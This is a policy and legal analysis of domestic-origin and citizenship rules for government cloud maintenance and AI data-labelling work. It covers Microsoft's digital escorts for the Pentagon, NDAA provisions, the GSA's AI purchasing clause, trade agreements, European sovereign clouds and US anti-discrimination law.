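
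Clearances don't prevent every leak. Jack Teixeira, an American air guardsman with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The records collected for vetting can also be stolen. About a decade ago, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for federal clearances.

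Much military data is sensitive but not classified. The Pentagon's cloud rules place material that directly supports military operations in Impact Levels 4 and 5. The American newsroom ProPublica reports that only U.S. citizens, U.S. nationals (mostly people from American Samoa) and permanent residents may handle this material. The export-law definition of a U.S. person is similar, but it also includes refugees and people granted asylum.

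A separate acquisition rule, *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, requires cloud providers to keep the government's data on American territory unless an official authorises otherwise. The rule restricts only where the data is kept, so it does not stop an engineer in Chengdu from sending instructions to a server in Virginia.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems remotely for nearly a decade, ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The Pentagon did not allow foreign persons to have access, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", U.S. citizens with security clearances who acted as go-betweens.

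If a server needed a software update, for example, an engineer in China filed a request and an escort in the United States picked it up. On a video call, the engineer briefly described the job and sent the necessary commands, which the escort pasted into the Pentagon's system. Microsoft told ProPublica that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, which was true in the sense that only the escort worked in the system directly.

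The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. In January 2025 Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts to Microsoft, advertised the job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a "secret" clearance, with particular technical skills listed as "nice to have". Some escorts were former soldiers with little programming experience. One told ProPublica that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers".

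Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if an engineer sent a program called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escort would have no idea. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Even 900 a month would have averaged only 18 per escort, so the escorts seem to have lacked knowledge more than time, although they also worked with engineers elsewhere.

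Federal guidance already addressed this weakness. Recommendations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, allowed uncleared or foreign maintenance workers if an escort was fully cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts reliably had the clearance but often lacked the technical skill, which is harder to verify because someone has to assess it rather than check a record.

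According to ProPublica, Microsoft's February 2025 security plan described screened operators who escorted "non-screened personnel". It did not mention that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts. An official reading the plan could have assumed that the unscreened staff were Americans awaiting background checks.

Microsoft said it also used automated code reviews and an internal approval process, and a former vice president pointed to audit logs as a further safeguard. Erickson thought the range of systems an engineer could disrupt was limited, and said an escort at least provided "a recording and a witness". No public evidence shows that an escorted engineer attacked the government. But the arrangement still gave the engineers a detailed view of how the Pentagon's cloud worked. Chinese officials could compel them to cooperate,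 and the escorts could do little about what the engineers learned.

Cost was one reason for the system. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, said the Pentagon had raised the idea of hiring U.S. citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. He rejected this because the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. He also argued that officials accepted other companies' software without knowing whether only Americans had written it. That is a fair criticism of the rule's consistency, but people who wrote a product years ago cannot send new commands to a live military system.

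A data vendor could easily reproduce the arrangement by having workers in another country choose the labels while citizens in Ohio clicked "submit". The vendor's records would then show an American workforce. A domestic-only rule therefore needs to cover the people who choose the labels as well as those who submit them.

Supervision would work better for some labelling than it did for cloud maintenance. A supervisor with no special training can see whether a box surrounds a truck, and could catch a foreign labeller who kept leaving trucks out. But the labeller has to look at the picture to draw the box, so if the picture is secret, no supervisor can keep the labeller from learning what is in it.

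### How the Pentagon and Congress responded

Microsoft said in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China to work on Pentagon systems. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access those systems. In August, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit.

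The Pentagon's new requirements were less strict than Hegseth's statement. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel* (2025) reports that in September the department banned vendors from using staff in China but still allowed "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems under escort. Escorts must now understand the code or system involved. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the worker, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

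Requiring a qualified escort reduces the savings from foreign labour. An escort who understands an update well enough to check it could often write it herself, so the Pentagon may end up paying two engineers for work one could do. The arrangement still makes sense when only a few people know a system well and one of them lives abroad.

Congress then banned certain people from using the Pentagon's cloud systems, directly or indirectly. The ban is in Section 1692 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed in December 2025. It applies even when an American escort supervises the work, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors.

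Published summaries differ on whom the ban covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of countries of concern, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations", and ProPublica likewise refers to anyone "based in" China and other adversarial countries.

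| Person | If the ban depends on citizenship | If the ban depends on location |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Chengdu | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen in Texas with a green card | Barred | Not barred |
| Chinese citizen in Singapore | Barred | Not barred |
| U.S. citizen in Shanghai | Not barred | Barred |
| Indian citizen in Shanghai | Not barred | Barred |
| Indian citizen in Hyderabad | Not barred | Not barred |

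Another rule may still restrict a worker whom Section 1692 does not bar. An Indian citizen in Hyderabad, for example, could work on the most sensitive unclassified systems only under escort.

The act more likely restricts access by location than by citizenship. In March 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began an audit that the act and its accompanying statement required. The announcement, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), describes the contractors as "located" in countries of concern. The citizenship reading probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, had proposed a ban on access by "individuals who are not citizens of the United States or allied" countries in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). The House draft kept the amendment's heading, and its main clause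 barred citizens of countries of concern, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA*. The final section's heading refers only to "certain individuals". GovWin IQ's description of the final law closely follows the draft, so it may repeat wording that Congress had changed.

This evidence is indirect, and a lawyer advising on the green card holder in Texas should rely on the enacted wording. The difference matters in practice because GovWin IQ recommends that contractors verify the citizenship of everyone who works on a Pentagon cloud contract. If the ban depends on location, that check could exclude the green card holder for no legal reason and miss an American who logs in from Shanghai.

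In data work, the ban would mainly affect labelling inside a Pentagon cloud system. It also covers receiving information about such a system, and Stefanik's draft listed examples, including how the data is organised and measurements of performance. Under wording like that, a company might break the law by telling a labeller in Chengdu how often a military model misses a truck, even if she saw only public pictures. The law would probably not apply to someone in Chengdu who ranks answers for a commercial chatbot that the Pentagon later buys, because she never uses the Pentagon's cloud.

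Section 1692 also requires Pentagon officials to review existing cloud contracts and report on how well the controls work. The first briefing to Congress was due by 1 June 2026, and then annually for three years. Microsoft's arrangement lasted nearly ten years partly because senior officials didn't know about it, so regular reports may help as much as the ban.

### The Sequoia labelling contract

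In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, awarded a data-labelling contract called Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence. The company, based in Falls Church, Virginia, does the labelling itself. The contract is worth up to $708 million over seven years and is the agency's largest labelling project so far.

Much of the work supports Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find and follow objects in surveillance images. The agency's outline, *NGA announces $708M data labeling RFP* (2024), also mentions models that process language and automate office work. Peter Kant, chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, told the Observer in *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* that staff would label everything from military equipment to changing coastlines and wildfire damage.

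The contract's conditions on citizenship, clearances and facilities are not public, because the NGA published only the outline and put the full request for proposals on a classified website. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* reports that Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems, so many of the workers probably need clearances. A worker who outlines burnt forest in a commercial satellite image may not need one, although a full set of labels could show which places the agency is watching.

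Enabled Intelligence employs its labellers directly and does not send the work abroad. The Observer reported that the company had more than 130 employees, 60% of them neurodivergent, a term that includes autistic people. Kant believes that many such workers are unusually good at concentrating on detail and recognising patterns, and that other employers overlook them. The company offers flexible hours and has a full-time coach for autistic staff.

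Enabled Intelligence also trained recruits before it needed them. In April 2024 it announced a plan to recruit and train 100 annotators with Melwood, a non-profit that helps people with disabilities find work (Melwood, 2024). Candidates could take a week-long course and then a paid internship. After the award, the company doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. Kant recalled asking people whether they could start on Tuesday. Since a clearance can take months, the new hires presumably either had one already or began with training and unclassified work.

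This case differs from that of the digital escorts partly because the work is easier to learn. Someone can learn the basics of labelling aircraft in a few weeks, but learning to maintain a cloud system takes years. Employers can more easily comply honestly with a domestic-only rule when they can train local people quickly.

Sequoia doesn't show that the United States could label everything this way. The $708 million is the most that agencies may order, and they could spend much less. Spread evenly over seven years, it comes to about $101 million a year, or nearly $780,000 for each of the company's 130 employees. To use it all, the company would have to grow a great deal or pass much of the money to partners. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* names BAE Systems' American subsidiary, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal as partners, and reports that only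 the first three years are firm, with an option for four more.

The award is also weak evidence that American labels are better. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reports that Enabled Intelligence beat Scale AI. Enabled Intelligence credits its success to accuracy, but the NGA has not published its reasons. Scale AI had worked on Maven for four years and presumably met the same security conditions, so nationality may not have distinguished the bidders.

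Other military work has gone abroad, including to African gig workers who did not know they were helping the U.S. military. Whether a project stays in the country seems to depend on its contract and the material involved.

### Section 1513 and data poisoning

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act deals with AI security without mentioning nationality. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover risks including data poisoning, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

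It must also cover insider threats, but the text refers to risks from "the workforce of the Department of Defense". A labeller in Nairobi who works for a vendor's subcontractor is not part of that workforce. The Pentagon could still address risks from her work as supply chain risks, the category in which Congress put data poisoning.

The framework could cover a data worker's labels even if it does not cover the worker. It applies to an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and to the system's components, including its weights, source code and the "data used in the development of such system". If the Pentagon bought a chatbot that Kenyan workers had helped to train by comparing answers, the framework would protect those comparisons. The contractual duties would apply directly only to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, so the chatbot's developer would have to write them into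 its own contracts for data work.

Congress told the Pentagon to make the requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology and to vary them between tasks such as development and storage. The strictest ones should give protection similar to that of national security systems, with priority for the most capable AI. Officials must also weigh the benefit of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. On those terms, a rule that excluded every foreign labeller from every project would be hard to justify. It would be easier to justify recording who labelled each item, or having several people check sensitive ones.

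A companion provision, Section 1512, requires a policy for AI used within the department that also addresses data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 matters more to data vendors because its requirements are supposed to be written into contracts.

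The new framework may take years to create duties for contractors. The Pentagon must first change its acquisition rules or do something similar, and Congress set no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) compares it with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing security programme for defence contractors that the framework is meant to extend. That programme began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025.

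Section 1513 set only one fixed date, 16 June 2026, for the Pentagon to give Congress a progress report. No framework or contract clause appears to have been published so far. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that officials will favour speed over security. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

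### The 2027 bill and the dispute with Anthropic

Congress could add a rule on data workers to the next defence act. The House version appeared on 13 May 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), and a committee sent the Senate version to the full chamber on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). In their July summary of the two drafts, Basumallik and colleagues list provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, but mention no restriction on data workers. However, a brief summary could leave out a minor clause, and legislators often add provisions late.

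The Pentagon's best-known dispute with an AI company was mainly about how the government could use the company's models, rather than who could work on them. Anthropic wanted to bar the government from using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration cancelled its contracts and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that Fortune (2026) describes as historically reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. In court in May, the government argued that the military could not depend on a company that might cut off service because of its "ideological" views (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

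That argument would apply equally if Anthropic had only American employees, since it could still have refused the contract and switched off the models. The dispute therefore gives little support to a nationality rule, even if some officials also worried about the company's foreign staff. The June order that did restrict those employees came from the Commerce Department, under export control law.

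## Domestic-origin rules in civilian government purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA) was writing a rule about where AI models come from while the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about how the military could use Claude. Much of the civilian government buys through contracts the GSA negotiates, so its standard terms affect many suppliers. The first draft of the rule might have excluded models trained on data labelled by foreign workers, but the version now in force is much looser.

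### The "American AI" draft

On 6 March 2026 the GSA proposed a clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, that would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines these as "AI systems developed and produced in the United States", although some law firms wrote in their summaries that the draft did not define the phrase. The draft also prohibited foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". It did not explain what counted as development, a component or a non-U.S. entity.

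The definition cites M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending. The memorandum made it government policy to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. The GSA turned this preference into a ban in its draft. The draft let an agency and a contractor renegotiate several paragraphs for a particular order, but not the one containing the ban.

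Suppose a San Francisco developer, whose engineers and computers are all American, trains a chatbot on a million comparisons made by workers in Nairobi. An official who thought every stage of development had to be American would reject the chatbot, while one who looked at where most of the work took place would accept it.

Whether the GSA draft's ban on foreign components applied might have depended on who employed the workers. If they worked for Sama, an American company, a U.S. entity arguably produced the comparisons, but if they did the same job for a Kenyan company, a non-U.S. entity did. It's also unclear whether the comparisons were a component at all, since a developer uses them in training and does not deliver them with the chatbot. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act settles that question for the Pentagon by counting development data as part of an AI system, but the GSA's draft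 did not address it.

### What contractors objected to

The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that even American developers use training data from abroad and employ people there. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, it asked whether a system would qualify if its developer's workforce was split equally between the United States and another country. It also asked about a foreign company with a large American business and an American company that ran its model on computers overseas. The draft clause did not address these cases.

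Proving compliance would have been difficult too. The Coalition doubted that any contractor could guarantee that everything in an AI system, "from semiconductors to training data sources", was free of foreign elements. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* notes that the company that signs a government contract usually cannot see the training data of the AI developers it buys from. To find out who made the labels, a consulting firm that resold a chatbot would have had to ask the developer, which would have had to ask its data vendor, which might have passed some of the work to a subcontractor years earlier. The firm would have been responsible for the answer's accuracy even if nobody had kept a record.

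The Coalition also warned that the clause could hurt American exporters. The Trump administration was pressing the European Union to relax its rules on keeping data in Europe, and European officials could cite an American-only clause as a reason to refuse.

The Coalition suggested a test based instead on who controls a model and where its weights are stored and run. Its members sell to the government, so they had an interest in a looser rule, but their test would be much easier to apply. Officials can look up a company's owners and inspect a data centre, but they can't tell from a finished model whether a Kenyan or an American labelled its training data. The test wouldn't protect against dishonest labellers, though, or create jobs for American ones.

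### The June revision

The GSA gave the industry more time to comment and published a new draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" models that met tests of U.S. jurisdiction and control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a preference for models from companies incorporated in the United States. Contractors could also use incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, if these created no risk of foreign control.

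GSA's proposed revisions removed the ban on non-American models but kept a preference for American ones. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* concluded that the American-only rule appeared to have been removed. It also described separate protections under which no foreign government could control a model or force anyone to disclose the U.S. government's data, and no adversary government could develop, manage or operate the model.

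Under this draft, contractors would have had to favour the San Francisco developer's chatbot because the developer is incorporated and controlled in the United States. The Kenyan comparisons would probably not have mattered. A French developer would not have been preferred even if it had hired only Americans to rank answers. The draft therefore gave developers no reason to hire American data workers.

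Foreign labels could still have been a problem if they created a risk of foreign control. It would be hard to argue that workers in Nairobi posed that risk, and easier to argue that a vendor answering to the Chinese government did. The GSA asked for comments on whether the clause dealt with foreign owners who might secretly change a model. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the move towards judging foreign ownership by risk.

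Other companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, still objected to the new draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

### The clause now in force

The GSA announced the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is a class deviation, meaning the agency changed its purchasing rules before formally amending its regulations. Such a change lasts until the GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Officials may also add the clause to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

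The final clause still has requirements about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, but contractors do not have to pass these on to the makers of "fully open" models or open-source components. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a fully open model is one whose weights, code and training data are all available for public inspection. The exception does not cover models with only their weights public, which include most well-known open models.

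The exception makes some sense as a defence against data poisoning, because outsiders can search published labels for suspicious patterns. But it would not help enforce a domestic-only rule, because a published comparison rarely shows who made it.

More important for data vendors, the clause's duties now apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this in the summer. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs. If workers ranked a chatbot's answers a year before an agency bought it, their employer never handled the agency's data, so the contractor has no duties to pass down to that vendor. But if the Department of Veterans Affairs bought a chatbot through a GSA contract and the developer paid a vendor to check its replies to veterans, that vendor would handle government data, and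 the clause would apply to it wherever its workers lived.

Few data workers should see such conversations anyway. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft kept earlier limits on human access to government data and barred contractors from training their models on it. A company that relies heavily on foreign labels should still check the final wording on origin, because the GSA rewrote much of the clause after June.

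A developer usually sells the government the same underlying model it sells to everyone else. If a future version of the clause did require American labels, the developer would have to train a separate model for the government, change how it trained all its models, or give up the contracts. A large developer could afford American workers for new comparisons, but it could not easily replace foreign labels in a model it had already trained.

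### How older purchasing laws treat services

The Buy American Act of 1933 is the best-known law of this kind, but it covers only goods and construction materials. The Department of Homeland Security lists the relevant part of the federal purchasing rules as "Buy American—Supplies". A manufactured product normally qualifies as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components make up at least 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Commercial information technology has long been exempt, so a chatbot would probably be exempt even if an official considered it a product.

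The Buy American Act does not usually forbid agencies to buy foreign goods. Instead, a civilian agency adds 20% to the price of a foreign bid before comparing it with the lowest American bid, or 30% if the American bidder is a small company. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to data work, but it would have little effect on the cheapest labelling. Adding 20% to a wage of $2 an hour brings it to $2.40, still far below the $15 that a typical American data worker earns. The agency would have to add 650% to make them equal.

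The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 covers many services. It applies to contracts above a threshold, which is roughly $175,000 for most federal purchases of goods and services. Officials adjust the thresholds about every two years, and the latest took effect in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Above the threshold, agencies must generally buy from the United States or a "designated country". These are mostly countries with a purchasing agreement with the United States, along with some of the world's poorest countries.

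For a service, what matters is where the company that provides it is established. The rules do not ask where its employees work. Suppose an agency wants a company to label 50,000 photographs of damaged bridges:

| Company established in | Workers in | Eligible under the Trade Agreements Act? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ohio | Yes |
| United States | Nairobi | Yes |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Normally no |
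| Kenya | Ohio | Normally no |
| Uganda | Kampala | Yes |

Uganda qualifies because it is one of the poorest countries, but Kenya does not qualify. Under these rules, an American company could win the contract and send all the photographs to Nairobi, while a Kenyan company that employed only Americans would normally be ineligible. A legislator who wants the work done in the United States would have to add that requirement separately.

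### What trade agreements allow

A separate condition could break promises the United States has made to other countries. The most important are in the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members include the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada. For contracts the agreement covers, an American agency must treat suppliers from other members as well as it treats American ones. It also may not discriminate against an American supplier for offering services from another member, or impose "offsets", which are conditions meant to encourage local development, such as requiring domestic content.

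Requiring all labelling under a large federal contract to take place in the United States could violate each of these promises. A British vendor with workers in Leeds could complain that it had lost the chance to compete. An American vendor that used the same workers could make the same complaint, but only through American procedures, because only governments can bring disputes to the World Trade Organization.

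The agreement does not protect most countries known for low-cost labelling. Kenya, India, Indonesia and the Philippines are not members, so the United States could exclude their companies from federal contracts without breaking it. Colombia isn't a member either, but its free trade agreement with the United States covers government purchasing, so a rule aimed at cheap foreign labour could be unlawful when applied to Colombia even if it is lawful for Kenya.

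The agreement also excludes small purchases and some kinds of data-processing service, so an agency's classification of a project may determine whether a foreign supplier has any rights.

Members may also set aside their commitments in order to protect essential security interests. This exception covers purchases of weapons and those "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". Each government judges for itself what action is necessary, so it has considerable freedom. Labelling satellite images for an intelligence agency would easily qualify. It would be much harder to argue that national security requires Americans to rank a chatbot's answers about camping permits. An official would have a stronger case for applying the exception to civilian AI if the domestic-labour rule covered only systems whose failure could do serious harm, such as those that help run the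 electricity grid.

A trade agreement may not stop a president who is determined to exclude a country's products for political reasons. On 16 September 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that aims to remove Canadian products from federal purchasing, according to Covington, although Canada belongs to the procurement agreement. The memorandum gave few details of how agencies should do this. Countries affected by such measures can retaliate against American suppliers.

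### New Jersey's call centre and the 2005 law

Some American states have gone further than the federal government and restricted where people do public work. New Jersey's case began in 2002, when eFunds, which ran the state's telephone line for welfare and food stamp recipients, moved the work from Wisconsin to Mumbai. Critics thought it absurd for the state to pay for workers in India to answer unemployed New Jersey residents' questions about their benefits.

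In 2003 New Jersey had eFunds move the work to Camden, one of the state's poorest cities. This reportedly added about $900,000 to the cost for roughly a dozen jobs, or about $75,000 a job. The new workers' wages and taxes offset some of that, and some of the workers might otherwise have needed welfare. Even so, the state could probably have helped more people by spending the money on training or wage subsidies.

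A 2005 New Jersey law requires that all work under state contracts primarily for services, including work by subcontractors, be done in the United States. Officials can make an exception if nobody in the country can provide the service, or if the requirement would conflict with federal law or the terms of a grant. A contractor that moves the work abroad is in breach, and the state can end the contract. Ohio's governor has imposed a similar ban by executive order.

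The law avoids some of the GSA draft's problems because it restricts specific work and covers that work in every subcontract. If New Jersey hired a vendor to label footage of its roads, the vendor could not send the footage to Manila. But if the state subscribed to a chatbot that Kenyans had already helped train, the law would probably not apply, since nobody did the training under the state's contract.

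New Jersey also had more freedom than the federal government because it is not one of the 37 American states covered by the procurement agreement. A covered state that copied the law would have to exempt many large contracts or risk a trade dispute.

The New Jersey law sets no condition on workers' citizenship. A dispute in Indiana around the same time was mostly about foreign workers inside the country. The state had hired the American arm of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, to update its computer system for unemployment claims. Tata planned to bring programmers from India to work in Indianapolis. After protests, the governor cancelled the $15.2 million contract in 2003, although the next-cheapest bid was $8.1 million higher. New Jersey's location rule would have allowed the project if the programmers did all the work in Indiana.

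### Europe's sovereign clouds

European governments have worried about the United States much as American officials worry about China. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. Europeans also fear that the American government could order an American provider to cut off their service.

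American companies responded by offering "sovereign clouds", with data centres in Europe and limits on who may operate them. Amazon Web Services opened its version in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, as part of a planned investment of €7.8 billion by 2040. It originally promised that only employees living in the European Union would operate and support the service, and later said it would gradually move to employing only EU citizens located in the EU. Amazon says governments and regulated industries want the service to run independently of its operations elsewhere.

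Microsoft chose a weaker condition in 2025. Engineers outside Europe can still connect to its European systems, but staff living in Europe must approve the connection and watch it live, and the system keeps a record that is hard to alter. This resembles the digital escorts Microsoft used for the Pentagon, and it has the same weakness if those staff lack technical skill.

France's SecNumCloud certificate, which the government requires for some sensitive public data, sets rules on ownership as well as staff. Providers must run the service from within the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may own more than 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together may own at most 39%.

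| Rule | Indian citizen living in Berlin | French citizen living in Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's original promise | May operate the service | May not |
| Amazon's later plan | May not | May not |
| Microsoft's rule | May operate the service | May connect under supervision |
| SecNumCloud | May operate the service | May not |

Amazon's move from EU residents to EU citizens as staff will exclude some people who are already subject to European courts. It may reassure a customer who fears that a foreign government could put pressure on an engineer through relatives at home. But it does little about the fear that led Europeans to ask for sovereign clouds, that the US government could give orders to Amazon itself. Amazon runs the service through separate German companies whose directors must obey European law, but the American parent still owns those companies and writes much of their software.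 The French ownership limits address the risk of US control more directly.

The European Commission now wants common rules. Covington describes the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as an attempt to set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud providers that sell to public bodies. If the rules are strict, American companies could lose European contracts for the same kind of reason the GSA first gave for excluding foreign AI.

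These services limit who can run the computers and help customers, much as Section 1692 does for the Pentagon's cloud, but not who can train AI models. Amazon's promise covers only Amazon's staff, so a ministry in Berlin could use its sovereign cloud to run a chatbot whose answers Kenyans had ranked. A hospital in Munich could store its scans there and, if data protection law allowed it, hire people in Manila to label them.

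## Checking workers' citizenship and location within the law

Federal law may bar an American company from hiring only citizens to label its data. It limits whom an employer may reject over citizenship, which documents it may demand and how it may check an applicant's background. Even a company that follows these rules may not know who is doing its work, because some data workers rent accounts that other people opened.

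### When a citizens-only policy is illegal

The main restriction is the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), which bars employers with at least four employees from rejecting applicants or dismissing workers because of their citizenship status. The ban protects citizens, U.S. nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and most green card holders. It doesn't protect people on work visas, so a company may reject an Indian engineer in Texas for being on a visa. Rejecting the engineer for being Indian is still illegal, because federal law separately bans discrimination by national origin.

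Green card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years of permanent residence. A permanent resident of thirty years who never applied therefore could not challenge a citizens-only policy, even though a recent green card holder could.

The ban on citizenship discrimination has an exception for cases where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. If a San Francisco developer decides on its own that only citizens may red-team its models and rejects a qualified refugee, it has probably broken the law, even if its security concerns are sincere. A vendor in Virginia may reject the same refugee for work on an intelligence agency contract that requires citizens.

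A vendor that must hire only citizens for some positions can't extend that condition to the rest of its work. Justice Department guidance allows a citizens-only policy only when a legal requirement applies to "the specific position". If a developer told a vendor to hire only citizens for an ordinary chatbot project, the vendor could not use the instruction as a defence, because the exception covers only government contracts.

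Legislators can use the exception to make citizens-only hiring lawful, but the text they write must require it. If a memorandum only encouraged developers to prefer citizens, rejected applicants could still bring claims against those developers. State legislatures also face another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has struck down many state laws that disadvantage permanent residents since 1971. New Jersey's law on state contracts avoids this problem by restricting where people work rather than their citizenship.

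An employer may also choose a citizen over a non-citizen if the two are equally qualified. This doesn't help a vendor that needs a thousand labellers and wants to turn away every refugee who passes the entrance test, because the vendor isn't choosing between two candidates for one job.

The table applies the ban to policies that a company might adopt by choice for its employees in the United States.

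| Policy | Protected people it excludes | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens with no other nationality | Dual citizens, U.S. nationals, recent green card holders, refugees, people granted asylum | No |
| Citizens | U.S. nationals, recent green card holders, refugees, people granted asylum | No |
| Citizens and green card holders | U.S. nationals, refugees, people granted asylum | No |
| U.S. persons, as the military export rules define them | None | Probably |
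| Anyone in the country with permission to work | None | Yes |

A "U.S. persons" policy is probably lawful because the military export rules define the term as everyone this statute protects plus the remaining green card holders. But employers shouldn't tell applicants that export law requires them to hire this way. According to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), the export rules contain no hiring requirements. A company can hire someone on a visa and then apply for a licence or assign them other tasks.

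### Clifford Chance and General Motors

In 2017 the law firm Clifford Chance used only U.S. citizens with no other nationality to read documents for a client, because military export rules covered the documents. Justice Department investigators concluded that this was probably illegal, since the rules would also have let green card holders, refugees, people granted asylum and dual citizens read them. The firm may have made the mistake because the rules count every nationality that a foreign person has held, but an American with a second passport is still a U.S. person.

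The restriction affected 36 placements over about three months, and Clifford Chance removed three people from the project. Under the Justice Department's 2018 *Settlement Agreement*, the firm paid a $132,000 penalty, about $3,700 per placement. It also offered lost wages, including $750 to the worker who had complained. The firm said it had acted in good faith, but the department maintained that the law makes no exception for honest mistakes. Clifford Chance settled without admitting a violation, so no judge ruled on that point.

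Document review is a lot like data labelling. Temporary workers, often recruited by a staffing company, read files on a screen and sort them into categories. *Staffing Co. For Clifford Chance Strikes Deal To End DOJ Case* (Monyak, 2020) reports that Clifford Chance's staffing company paid more than $27,000 in its own settlement. The ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm and staffing company resolve claims over discrimination in hiring* reports that another law firm, Arnold & Porter, and its staffing company paid $56,500. A data vendor may therefore have to pay even if its client asked for the restriction.

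For two years, Clifford Chance had to log clients' requests for citizenship limits, recording the number of positions and the exact rule or contract wording behind each request. The same log would help a data vendor distinguish projects that need citizens from those whose citizenship condition was copied from an old contract.

American employers must confirm on Form I-9 that every new employee may work in the country. The employee chooses which papers to show from an official list, and those papers need not reveal whether the person is a citizen. An export check serves a different purpose, to find out whether someone is a U.S. person. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that it had combined the two checks and had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport to get a job.

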